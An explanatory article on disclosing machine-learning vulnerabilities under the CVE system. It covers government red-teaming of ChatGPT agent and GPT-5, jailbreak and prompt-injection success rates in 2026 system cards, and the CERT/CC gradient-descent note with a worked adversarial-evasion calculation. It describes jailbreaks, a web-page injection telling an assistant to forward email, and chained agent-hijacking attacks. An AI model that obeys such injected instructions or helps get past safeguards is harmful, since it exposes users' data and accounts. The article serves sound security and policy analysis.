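# Disclosure of adversarial vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems

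## How software flaws get a public record, and three reasons some never do

A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours in a system that lets someone violate its security policy, written or unwritten. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about such flaws, usually first the company or project that can fix the product and later everyone who runs it. Most disclosure procedures were developed for ordinary software. Since 1999 they have centred on a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, in which a disclosed flaw gets a number (a CVE ID) and a short entry (a CVE record).

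Some flaws in machine-learning systems are ordinary programming mistakes. Others lie in what a model has learned from data, and an attacker may be able to exploit them with just a carefully chosen image or sentence. Published research on such attacks goes back to at least 2004, but it developed largely apart from the people who manage vulnerabilities professionally. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports between the people who find flaws and the people who can fix them. Spring and colleagues also gave three reasons why a flaw may never get an ID. They thought two of these applied to machine learning without much trouble, but the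 one about shared flaws did not.

### The life of an ordinary flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular web server leaks fragments of other people's data when it receives a malformed request. The CVE program does not require any particular disclosure policy, but researchers commonly use coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to the supplier, both sides keep it secret while the supplier prepares a fix, and they agree on a date to make it public.

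The flaw gets its ID at some point in this exchange. IDs come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign them within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. Others include researchers, bug-bounty companies, national response teams and CERT/CC. There were about 120 CNAs in 2020. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the program, largely on money from the Department of Homeland Security.

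The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, the first chance to assign an ID. A CNA should assign one only if it has reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, the vulnerability is public or on its way to becoming public, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. It should do so whether or not anyone has fixed the product. If a flaw is already public and the best-placed CNA declines to act or lets 72 hours pass, a body higher up in the program has to decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if there is, find another CNA to assign the ID.

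The supplier then releases a repaired version and an advisory. The CNA should add the CVE record to the public list within 24 hours of disclosing the ID, and must do so within 72. The record names at least one affected product, describes the flaw, and links to at least one public page about it.

It also has to state the type or cause of the flaw. The program recommends using a term from a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which covers general kinds of mistake. For example, "buffer overflow", where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, is a CWE entry, while a buffer overflow in certain versions of one browser is a vulnerability and gets a CVE ID. Any number of CVE IDs can point to the same CWE entry.

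The record then passes from the CVE list to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's analysts have traditionally "enriched" each record with a severity score and details of the affected product versions. Security teams rely on this data to automate their defences and decide what to fix first.

The chain ends with a company that runs the web server on a few hundred machines. Its scanner typically identifies the software and looks up its recorded flaws, rather than testing for the flaw itself. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, and a simple lookup links the machine to CVE-2017-9788, so the company knows to install a newer release. The lookup won't find a flaw that has no ID.

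This is why Spring and colleagues argue that CVE IDs, more than vulnerabilities, drive vulnerability management. The one exception they allow is website owners, who mostly deal with configuration mistakes and work from lists of general weaknesses. Regulation makes the IDs matter more. The NVD accepts only flaws with a CVE ID, and when a US government rule requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". On that reading, a federal civilian agency doesn't have to patch a flaw without an ID, however well researchers understand it.

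### More records, and less analysis of each

CNAs gave out IDs for about 1,500 vulnerabilities in 1999, and by August 2020 the list held about 140,000. It now grows by about that much in little more than a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records in 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the following morning. There were 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools.

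Attackers exploit only around 1.4% of these flaws, a share VulnCheck finds stable, but they are getting quicker. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck measured a median of 120 days between publication and first exploitation in 2025, and 80 days in the first half of 2026. In one case, VulnCheck's decoy machines caught a first attempt to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the NVD. A public record informs attackers as well as defenders, which is much of the reason for preparing the fix before publication.

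The NVD could not keep pace, at first because it had too few analysts. According to an inspector general's report described in Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse in February 2024 and remained short of them until late November. The number of unprocessed records was around 13,000 at one point in 2024 and passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. The inspector general also found that much of the analysts' work duplicated other people's, since nearly 80% of submissions already had a severity score. The same report projected that reported vulnerabilities would surpass 60,000 in 2026, and the actual number was far higher by November.

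On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, they did not catch up (NIST, 2026). The NVD still lists every CVE record, but NIST now gives priority to flaws listed in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs going forward*, 2026). All other flaws count as lowest priority. NIST moved the unanalysed backlog from before March 2026 into an unscheduled category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one.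 Users can ask by email for the analysis of a particular record.

The definition of critical software covers operating systems, web browsers, identity management, backup tools, network monitoring and several other categories, none of which is machine-learning software. A flaw in a machine-learning library can still qualify for NIST's analysis, for instance if attackers already exploit the flaw, if a federal agency runs the library, or in some cases if a listed product depends on the library. Otherwise, the flaw's NVD record will probably contain only the data the CNA chose to provide. A flaw still needs an ID to enter the ordinary process, but since April an ID alone is no longer enough to get NIST's analysis. These arrangements may change again. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how it should modernise the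 database.

### Three reasons for the absence of a record

The reasons that Spring and colleagues give are these:

1. Someone finds the flaw during product development, and the developer fixes it without making it public.
2. Nobody can fix the flaw independently of another vulnerability.
3. The finder plans to sell the flaw or otherwise use it in attacks.

They were working from version 3.0 of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020). The program has since rewritten that document as version 4.0, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which took effect in August 2024. A smaller revision followed in May 2025, and version 4.2.0 has applied since 25 August 2026. The latest changes kept the substance of the provisions that correspond to the three reasons and renumbered only one of them.

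| What stands in the way | Version 4.0 | Version 4.2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention to publish | 4.2.5 | 4.2.5 | A CNA must not assign an ID unless the flaw is public or someone else will probably disclose it |
| Product never released | 4.2.10 | 4.2.10 | A CNA should not assign an ID |
| Flaw in a library | 4.1.12 | 4.1.11 | Updating the library does not count as a new vulnerability in the product that uses it |
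| Shared code | 4.2.13 | 4.2.13 | All products with the same vulnerable code share one ID |
| Complete interdependence | 4.2.15 | 4.2.15 | The flaws count as one vulnerability with one ID |
| Secrecy for use in attacks | none | none | No CNA hears of the flaw |

Developers routinely fix flaws privately before release, and for most products nobody would object. They review code, run automated tests and feed programs random input to see whether they crash. If they remove a flaw before anyone outside has the product, outsiders don't need to do anything. The provision on unpublished flaws is a prohibition, while the one on unreleased products is now a recommendation. Spring and colleagues had read the 2020 predecessor of the second provision as a requirement.

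The rules are less clear once a product is out. Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. Many large language models run only on their developers' servers, where the developer can fix a flaw without customers installing anything or noticing the change. Flaws in hosted services can still get CVE records, and the program has a tag for services that exist only in hosted form. But if customers have nothing to install and no risk to assess, the case for publication depends on "significant harm", which the CNA judges, and the CNA is often the supplier itself.

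A flaw shared by several products may well have a record, but not a separate one for each product. Two flaws get separate IDs if someone can fix one without fixing the other. Two browsers that each contain a buffer overflow get two IDs, because each maker repairs its own code. Two products that include the same faulty library share one ID, and their suppliers' advisories should refer to the library's.

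Assigning IDs is harder when products share a design but no code. Spring and colleagues sort vulnerable things into four levels, from lowest to highest: a particular configuration, an implementation (the program as distributed), a protocol (an agreed way for programs to communicate), and an algorithm. A flaw at one level passes down to whatever uses it. Under rule 4.2.14, if there is a secure way to use the design, every implementation that gets it wrong receives its own ID. For example, computer arithmetic with decimal fractions has well-known pitfalls and ways to avoid them, so a program that falls into one has a flaw of its own. If there is no secure way to use the design, the design itself receives a single ID. The algorithm MD5, which computes short fingerprints of files, has such an ID (CVE-2004-2761) because researchers showed that two different files can have the same fingerprint.

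A CNA that is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently should assign one ID, but if it is unsure whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should assign separate IDs. Both kinds of doubt are likely with machine learning, where competing companies' products may use the same training method and similar data but none of each other's code. CERT/CC has described a flaw in a training method itself, in a note on gradient descent that has a CERT/CC number but no CVE ID.

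The rules have no provision for flaws that people keep secret to use in attacks, and one would probably achieve little, because the rules bind CNAs and a finder who wants to sell or use a flaw has no reason to contact one. The lack of a record may be temporary. Once defenders detect an attack and work out which flaw it used, a CNA can assign an ID as usual. Until then the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that others can use it while the vendor is unaware of it or has not yet fixed it. Tracing an attack to its flaw is already very difficult for conventional software, as Spring and colleagues point out, because criminals buy ready-made attack tools and defenders often cannot tell which vulnerability a tool used.

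### Attacks on what a model has learned

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or queries to make the model misbehave or leak information. There are several basic kinds, which exploit different things.

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. The standard example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a self-driving car's vision system mistakes for another sign. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A spammer might repeatedly report his own messages as legitimate until a filter that learns from such reports lets them through. In data extraction, the attacker gets information out of the model without changing its behaviour, for example by questioning a chatbot until it reproduces a stranger's phone number from its training text.

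The other two mostly concern language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, for instance because the user has framed the request as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, the victim is usually the user. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the reader's email, which an AI assistant carries out when the reader asks it to summarise the page.

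Researchers distinguish full access, where the attacker has a copy of the model and can inspect its parts, from query access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Full access makes attacks easier, but query access is often enough, and in special cases researchers have reconstructed a model almost exactly from queries alone.

The CVE process works well for one kind of machine-learning flaw, coding errors in software libraries. For example, CVE-2018-10055 identifies a memory-handling mistake in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building and running models. The mistake is in specific lines of code in specific versions, so the maintainers can correct it and a scanner can find machines that still run an affected version, just as with any other software.

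When stickers on a stop sign fool an image classifier, the software is running exactly as its programmers wrote it, so there is no faulty line to correct. The error lies in the model object, which is the trained model with its weights, the numbers that the training process set without anyone choosing them individually. The developer can retrain the model, but different stickers may fool the new version, and Spring and colleagues remark that nobody knows in principle how to prevent such attacks. Whether a vulnerability exists also depends on how the model is used. Stickers on stop signs were not a security problem for machine learning until people connected image classifiers to cars.

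Models are still within the scope of the CVE program. A CNA must not refuse an ID merely because the technology is machine learning (rule 4.2.3), and Spring and colleagues thought a trained model object was "fairly clearly a product" that could receive one. A rule on detection may be the more serious obstacle. Under version 4.0 of the rules, CNAs were not to treat bypassing a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the supplier had claimed that it would catch a specific pattern. The CVE Program reworded this in version 4.2.0 as rule 4.1.6, which says that the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

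A classifier that looks for malicious files is surely an imperfect detector in this sense, and a chatbot's trained refusals arguably are too. If so, much evasion and jailbreaking would fall outside CVE. But a researcher whose attack nearly always works could argue that the defence is fundamentally ineffective, in which case the exception would apply. The rule does not mention models, so the outcome will depend largely on how individual CNAs read it.

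Machine-learning flaws fit more easily into general categories. In 2020, MITRE already had one CWE entry for adversarial attacks, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition that handles maliciously altered inputs badly. A taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard researchers listed eleven ways to deliberately make a machine-learning system fail, and Spring and colleagues suggested that it could yield at least ten more CWE entries. A CWE entry gives developers a name for a mistake, but it doesn't identify which of a company's products contain it or provide a version number for a scanner to look up.

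## Flaws fixed before release: government testing of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

People who run a product use CVE records to learn when to install a fix or take precautions, so a flaw that the developer removes before release doesn't need a record. Spring and colleagues expected the same to be true of machine learning, where researchers and policy bodies were already recommending tests before release.

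The reasoning depends on three assumptions that usually hold for software. The first is that the fix removes the flaw for every input that could trigger it. The second is that the flaw exists only in the unreleased version or, if older versions also have it, that the developer treats it in those versions as an ordinary vulnerability. The third is that a released version stays the same until the user updates it, so users can find out whether theirs has the flaw. In 2025 two government institutes tested OpenAI's products around the time of their release, and OpenAI published enough about the results to show how well these assumptions hold for large language models.

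### The tests of 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts for its user by operating a web browser and running code, and that can read connected accounts such as Google Drive. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, followed in August. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, did the testing under voluntary agreements with OpenAI.

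UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology, and if so passed it to a second model, which judged whether the response was safe to show. OpenAI also scanned conversations to find users it should ban. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a system to answer a range of prohibited questions.

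This work began in May and continued through both launches, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, model versions without certain guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could examine others separately, and disabled the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again.

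The first rounds of testing used o3, a model that OpenAI had already released, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported on launch day that it had patched all seven. In September it said the whole collaboration had produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, but did not say how many came before each launch. Some of these reports led to engineering changes in the products, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers.

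OpenAI had also recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who made 179 submissions from a pre-release version. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, the company either patched the problem behind each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, which overcame only some of the layers of safeguards.

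CAISI used early access to learn how ChatGPT agent worked, but it found the flaws after launch, by attacking the released product. It found two previously unknown, conventional security flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

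Users learned of this on 12 September, eight weeks after launch. OpenAI explained what the flaws would have allowed, but did not name the faulty component, provide a CVE ID, give the date of CAISI's report or say whether anyone else had used the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short statements that describe no flaw and refer readers to the companies' posts. The public's knowledge of these flaws therefore comes from OpenAI, as does the report that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

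### Partial fixes

Some of the fixes probably removed the flaw entirely, as a software fix can. For example, UK AISI found configuration mistakes that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Sending that content through moderation closes that particular gap. The same presumably applies to the two conventional flaws in CAISI's chain.

Retraining a classifier is less certain to work. Training it on seven successful attacks teaches it to recognise those seven and possibly similar ones. OpenAI improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI and tested it on the same set, which mostly shows that known attacks had stopped working. UK AISI's continued search for attacks is better evidence. Towards the end, finding universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered so many moderation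 flags that OpenAI would probably have noticed and eventually banned a real attacker. The fixes therefore made attacks harder to develop and hide, though OpenAI acknowledged that people might still discover unknown universal jailbreaks after deployment.

The same system card gives figures for prompt injection. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent to resist malicious instructions on web pages, and tested it on scenarios from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attacks by people looking for weaknesses). In the visual browser, the agent disregarded irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. When an attack required it to fetch sensitive data for the attacker, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. These figures are for the model alone. In software terms, OpenAI released the product with a known flaw and mitigated it with monitors,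 filters and requests for users to confirm certain actions.

When a fix is incomplete, CVE Program rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new ID or use an existing ID. If nobody recorded the original flaw, there is no existing ID to use, and a researcher who later finds a variant cannot tell from public records whether it is new.

Some evidence suggests that training also works against attacks a developer doesn't already have. OpenAI used AI attackers to build fixed sets of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra's refusal rates were high across the tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found that prompt-injection success rates were declining.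 But OpenAI itself expects prompt injection to remain a long-term security challenge, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

### Flaws that released models share

The seven universal attacks show that a flaw found before one product's release can also affect a product already in use. UK AISI started on o3, which people were already using, and the attacks carried over to a product still in development. OpenAI reported that it had patched the attacks but did not say whether o3 users received the same protection. The recommendation against IDs for unreleased products (rule 4.2.10) would apply to the ChatGPT agent prototypes but not to o3.

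The attacks may have mattered little for o3 in practice. UK AISI had special access, the version it tested may have differed from the public one, and a jailbreak does less damage in a model with little dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can't judge this from what OpenAI published.

The same question arises with later models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in service, refused 59%. About two in five of these requests therefore got past the older model's trained refusals, though they might still fail against the real product, which also has classifiers. In the similar tests in Astra's system card, the attackers had instructions to beat earlier models, so low scores for those models are to be expected. But a software company that learned this much about its current version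 while testing the next one would normally issue an advisory for customers who stay on the current one. Some attacks also work on other companies' models, so even more people may have reason to want the information.

Spring and colleagues pointed out that some versions of a model, such as those from training or internal development, exist too briefly to deserve an ID. The CVE rules set no minimum lifetime, but they call for a public notice, which makes sense only if a version lasts long enough for people to react. OpenAI, for example, kept changing its prototypes between rounds of UK AISI's attacks, so a record for one of them would have been useless by the time anyone read it.

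Other models remain available for years. Spring and colleagues mention YOLOv2, an object detector that had been available since 2016. They also point out that every trained model was then vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so if each model object got its own records, every released machine-learning system would have open CVE IDs.

An attack found on one version of a model can also work on later versions. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from previous testing periods to make sure that Astra resists them. This amounts to a list of vulnerabilities organised by attack rather than by model version, which is arguably a better arrangement for jailbreaks than the one CVE uses. However, only OpenAI and those it chooses to tell can consult the list.

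### Unannounced changes to hosted services

ChatGPT agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company could repair the flaws CAISI found in a day, without users having to install anything. Few software suppliers can protect all their users that quickly. But users see no difference in the product after such a repair and cannot tell on which days they were exposed.

The CVE Program covers hosted services. A record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if all its known products exist only as hosted services (rule 5.1.11.1). This tag would have little purpose if fixing a flaw on the supplier's servers always made a record unnecessary. If a product has no version numbers, a CNA can identify the affected product by dates instead. Microsoft, for example, published a record for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it had fixed on its own servers.

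Whether the flaws CAISI found should have had records depends mainly on rule 4.2.2.2, which is met if a flaw could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act or assess their risk. The ability to control a user's session remotely and impersonate him on other sites looks like significant harm. The second condition is less clear, because nobody had anything to install after the repair. But a company whose staff had used the agent in the days beforehand might reasonably have wanted to check the accounts the agent had opened.

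OpenAI then made the flaws public itself, which strengthens the case for a CVE ID. The main obstacle is that it published few details. Its post doesn't give the type of vulnerability, which a CVE record must state. A CNA might also think significant harm was unlikely, because the attack needed several steps and considerable expertise. The case for a record still seems fairly strong, and OpenAI could have supplied the missing details once it had fixed the product.

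The case is weaker for the jailbreaks. Help with a biological weapon would plainly be significant harm, but a CNA could say that an attack on the monitors only bypasses a detector, which the rules mostly do not count as a vulnerability. Two of the rules together also favour silence, because rule 4.2.2.2 only recommends disclosure, and rule 4.2.5 forbids an ID if the supplier does not publish the flaw and nobody else is expected to.

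OpenAI's own published procedure for attacks discovered after ChatGPT agent's launch also had no step for disclosing them, even to customers. OpenAI collected reports from social media, from its monitoring of users' queries, and from a bug bounty open to selected researchers. Its staff would then check that an attack worked, patch the automated systems, update the safety tests and consider whether to retrain the model.

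### The case for silence

OpenAI withheld the details of prompt-injection attacks on ChatGPT agent "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". This argument is familiar from software security, where many people reject it once a fix is available. It is stronger for language models. A software supplier has usually fixed a flaw before publishing it, so the details help attackers only against customers who haven't updated. But if retraining has only partly fixed a model's flaw, attackers can use a published attack to find variants that work against everyone.

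Publication could also make it harder for OpenAI to detect attackers while they experiment. UK AISI could see the monitors' reasoning as it developed its attacks, and it did not risk a ban. Outsiders would have to experiment on the live service, where OpenAI hopes to notice them long before they succeed. If they could copy a finished attack from an advisory, they would skip most of that experimentation. Biological misuse could cause extreme harm, and nobody outside OpenAI could patch the model in response.

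These are good reasons to keep methods secret, at least until a fix has held up for some time. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the dates when a flaw was found and fixed, the products affected (including older ones), or an estimate of how completely the fix worked. CVE records don't need to include instructions for an attack, and OpenAI's account of CAISI's findings describes the consequences of two flaws without giving such instructions.

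Private testing provides some of the benefits of disclosure. UK AISI knew the attacks, could retry them after each repair, and had no product to sell, so it could check the company's claim that a patch worked. But it could do this only while the company granted access, and readers of the two institutes' statements cannot see the results.

### Rates and individual attacks in the system cards of 2026

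By 2026 developers were publishing considerably more numbers about attacks on their models. These numbers are usually success rates over a collection of attacks, not descriptions of individual attacks.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect it in production. In one test, automated attackers could read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all *n*. This is a demanding standard. If an attack works on 1% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

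In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. Failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan run 1,810 selected attacks on the model, covering coding, tool use and computer use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, is a useful comparison. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the card's main figures on these attacks, and VentureBeat gives the figures for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8.

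| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
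| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The two companies may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, or different safeguards, so it is safer to compare models from the same company than to rank Astra against Opus 5. The zero for Opus 5 applies to Anthropic's own software and the attacks in that test.

Rates like these help a company decide whether to let an agent read its email. The browser figures for Opus 4.8 are especially informative because they show that most of the protection came from safeguards around the model. Developers have not always published this much. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave no success rates by type of use or by number of attempts, and that Google claimed increased resistance to prompt injection in its Gemini 3 card without giving absolute rates. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered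 only known attacks on connectors, the links to a user's other accounts and applications. The Gray Swan results for Astra are a clear improvement because they cover 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

The rates give little information about any particular flaw. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that some of the 1,810 attacks work on it, but a company still using the model cannot tell from the figure which ones work, or whether OpenAI has since done anything about them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* mentions a program of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" but does not describe any attack that the program found.

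## A flaw shared by a training method: the CERT/CC note on gradient descent

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT agent because the flaws were in a product it controlled. Other flaws come from a method that many developers use, so repairing one product does not fix the others. Spring and colleagues examined this problem using a real advisory, vulnerability note VU#425163, which CERT/CC published on 19 March 2020 and last updated that June. The note has never listed a CVE ID.

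### The note

The note concerns gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. CERT/CC warned that anyone who can influence the items a network classifies can, with enough effort, make it give a wrong answer of their choice. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware. Attackers need less effort if they have more access to the system or know more about its training.

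The note gives three examples. An attacker who supplies an audio clip can make a speech recogniser transcribe it as any sentence the attacker chooses. Special glasses frames can make a face recogniser mistake the wearer for a specific other person. In March 2019, stickers on a closed road course made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes, and in January 2020 researchers showed similar attacks using projected images.

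CERT/CC's notes usually concern particular products, but this flaw is generic, so the note names no affected company and CERT/CC notified none. The note gives no reason for its publication, but the paper by Spring and colleagues, which three of the note's four authors also worked on, suggests one. A widely followed list had counted over 1,900 papers on these attacks since 2014, yet the people who ran machine-learning systems were apparently not getting the information they needed. CERT/CC was presumably trying to reach them with an advisory in a format that security teams already used.

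CERT/CC also defines the flaw formally. Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label, and *f*(θ, *x*) the network's answer when its weights are θ. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the answer is. Ideally, training would find the weights with the lowest average loss:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[*L*(*f*(θ, *x*), *y*)]

Finding θ* exactly is often infeasible for a neural network, so developers use gradient descent to find weights that are good enough. According to the CERT/CC note, an attacker can then take an input *x* with label *y* and find another input, *x*′, that differs from *x* by less than ε but gets a different label.

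### How gradients help an attacker

A gradient is a list of slopes. For each number that somebody could adjust, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall. In training, the numbers to adjust are the weights. The developer calculates the gradient on some examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ*L*

Here η is the step size. An attacker can make nearly the same calculation, but he adjusts the input instead of the weights and tries to raise the loss.

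A classifier with two features is enough to show this. Suppose it decides whether an object is a stop sign from its redness, *x*₁, and its roundness, *x*₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is

*s* = 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ − 0.5

and it answers "stop sign" if *s* is above zero. A faded sign with redness 0.6 and roundness 0.3 scores 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the classifier gets it right.

A common way to turn the score into a probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which here gives about 0.525. The usual loss is then −ln *p*. Its gradient with respect to the weights is −(1 − *p*)(*x*₁, *x*₂), and its gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − *p*)(3, −4), or about (−1.43, 1.90). To increase the loss, the attacker should make the sign slightly less red and slightly rounder, in the proportion 3 to 4. A move of length 0.03 in that direction changes the features to 0.582 and 0.324. The new score is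 1.746 − 1.296 − 0.5 ≈ −0.05, so the classifier no longer classifies the sign as a stop sign.

The direction of the change matters. If the attacker instead adds 0.024 to the sign's redness and 0.018 to its roundness, the change is just as large, but the score stays at exactly 0.1.

This effect grows with the number of features. An image classifier might read 150,000 numbers and give each a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01, always in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.004. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change that a person would hardly notice.

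Many neural networks behave almost linearly over small distances, so an attacker can take a short step, recalculate the gradient and take another. An attacker who can only query the model cannot calculate the gradient directly, but can often estimate it from its outputs.

CERT/CC's definition calls ε "arbitrary". If this means that the attack works however small a change the attacker is allowed, the definition is too strong, because the faded sign is 0.1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.02 away from the point where the answer flips, and no smaller change will flip it. More plausibly, it means that the necessary change is usually small enough to escape notice. But this reading fits some of the note's own examples badly, since glasses frames and stickers on a road are quite visible.

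Gradient descent is also probably not the cause. The stop-sign classifier would have the same weakness if somebody had set the same weights by hand. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour models among those that attackers can easily fool, and developers don't usually train either by gradient descent. CERT/CC acknowledged that other kinds of machine-learning system have failures too, and limited its note to systems trained by gradient descent. But a developer who switched to another training method couldn't assume the problem would go away.

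### Configurations, implementations, protocols and algorithms

Whether such a flaw can have a CVE ID depends partly on what it is a flaw in. Spring and colleagues give examples for each of their four levels of abstraction:

| Level | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An administrator lets every user overwrite a Linux machine's system programs | The administrator |
| Implementation | A memory error in TensorFlow (CVE-2018-10055) | The software's maintainers |
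| Protocol | A flaw in Bluetooth (CVE-2019-9506) | The protocol's designers, then everyone who implements it |
| Algorithm | MD5 gives two files the same fingerprint (CVE-2004-2761) | Everyone who uses the algorithm |

Most CVE IDs are for flaws in implementations, where a supplier can state which versions are affected. Configuration mistakes don't normally get IDs, since the software itself isn't flawed. Giving a protocol flaw a single ID is useful because it makes clear that the protocol's designers are responsible for repairing it.

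Algorithm flaws are rare in this system. Before machine learning, people mostly used the term for flaws in cryptography, such as those researchers found in the DES cipher in the early 1990s. Spring and colleagues think the last case was probably in 2008, when attacks on MD5 became practical and CERT/CC published a note about them. Their slides for a 2021 talk omit algorithms from both the list of things that get CVE IDs (implementation and protocol flaws) and the list of things that don't (individual machines, general categories and configuration errors).

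MD5 is still a precedent. The CVE Program cites MD5's ID in its current rule 4.1.13 as an example of how faster computers can make an old algorithm insecure. The rule lets CNAs treat such changes as new vulnerabilities. This seems to suit machine learning, where a classifier's harmless error can become dangerous once someone puts the classifier in a car.

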